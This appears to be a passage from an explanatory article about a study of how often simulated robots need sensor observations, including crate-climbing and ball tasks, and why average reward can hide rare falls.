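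$$\mathrm{VoSI}(s,h) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward with every observation}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward without observations for } h \text{ steps}].$$

Most of the robots did as well with one observation every five steps as with one at every step. In three tabletop tasks, including threading the needle, performance dropped little even when the robots observed the scene only once, at the start. Where observations mattered, they often mattered only briefly. In one run of the ball task, the critical information arrived at step 20, after which the ball was certain to land in the cup.

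These results depend on the test conditions. The first observation was complete and exact, and the simulated world was predictable, so a robot with a perfect model would never have needed another observation. In a simple grid world, sensing became more valuable as the outcomes of moves became more random. In a pole-balancing task, a robot with exact position readings could manage with a tenth of them, but one that estimated positions from camera images did worse as soon as it skipped any.

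In a further test, a simulated four-legged robot climbed onto crates. For crates more than 20 cm high, it needed an up-to-date depth image just before climbing, but the image helped little once the robot had a foot on the crate. For crates under 15 cm, it didn't need a recent image. The researchers left its joint and balance sensors on throughout.

None of these tests resembles the puddle, where the robot has never had a complete observation and can't predict the depth from what it has already seen. Average reward can also hide rare accidents. If leaving out a touch raised the chance of a fall from 0.1% to 1%, the success rate would drop only from 99.9% to 99%. The touch would look unnecessary on a graph of average performance, even though the robot would fall ten times as often without it.

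Krishna and colleagues' method is still useful for finding unnecessary measurements, as long as the tester counts unsafe actions instead of measuring average reward. The tester should run the test in simulation or on recorded terrain, because withholding measurements can cause the accidents that the test is meant to count.
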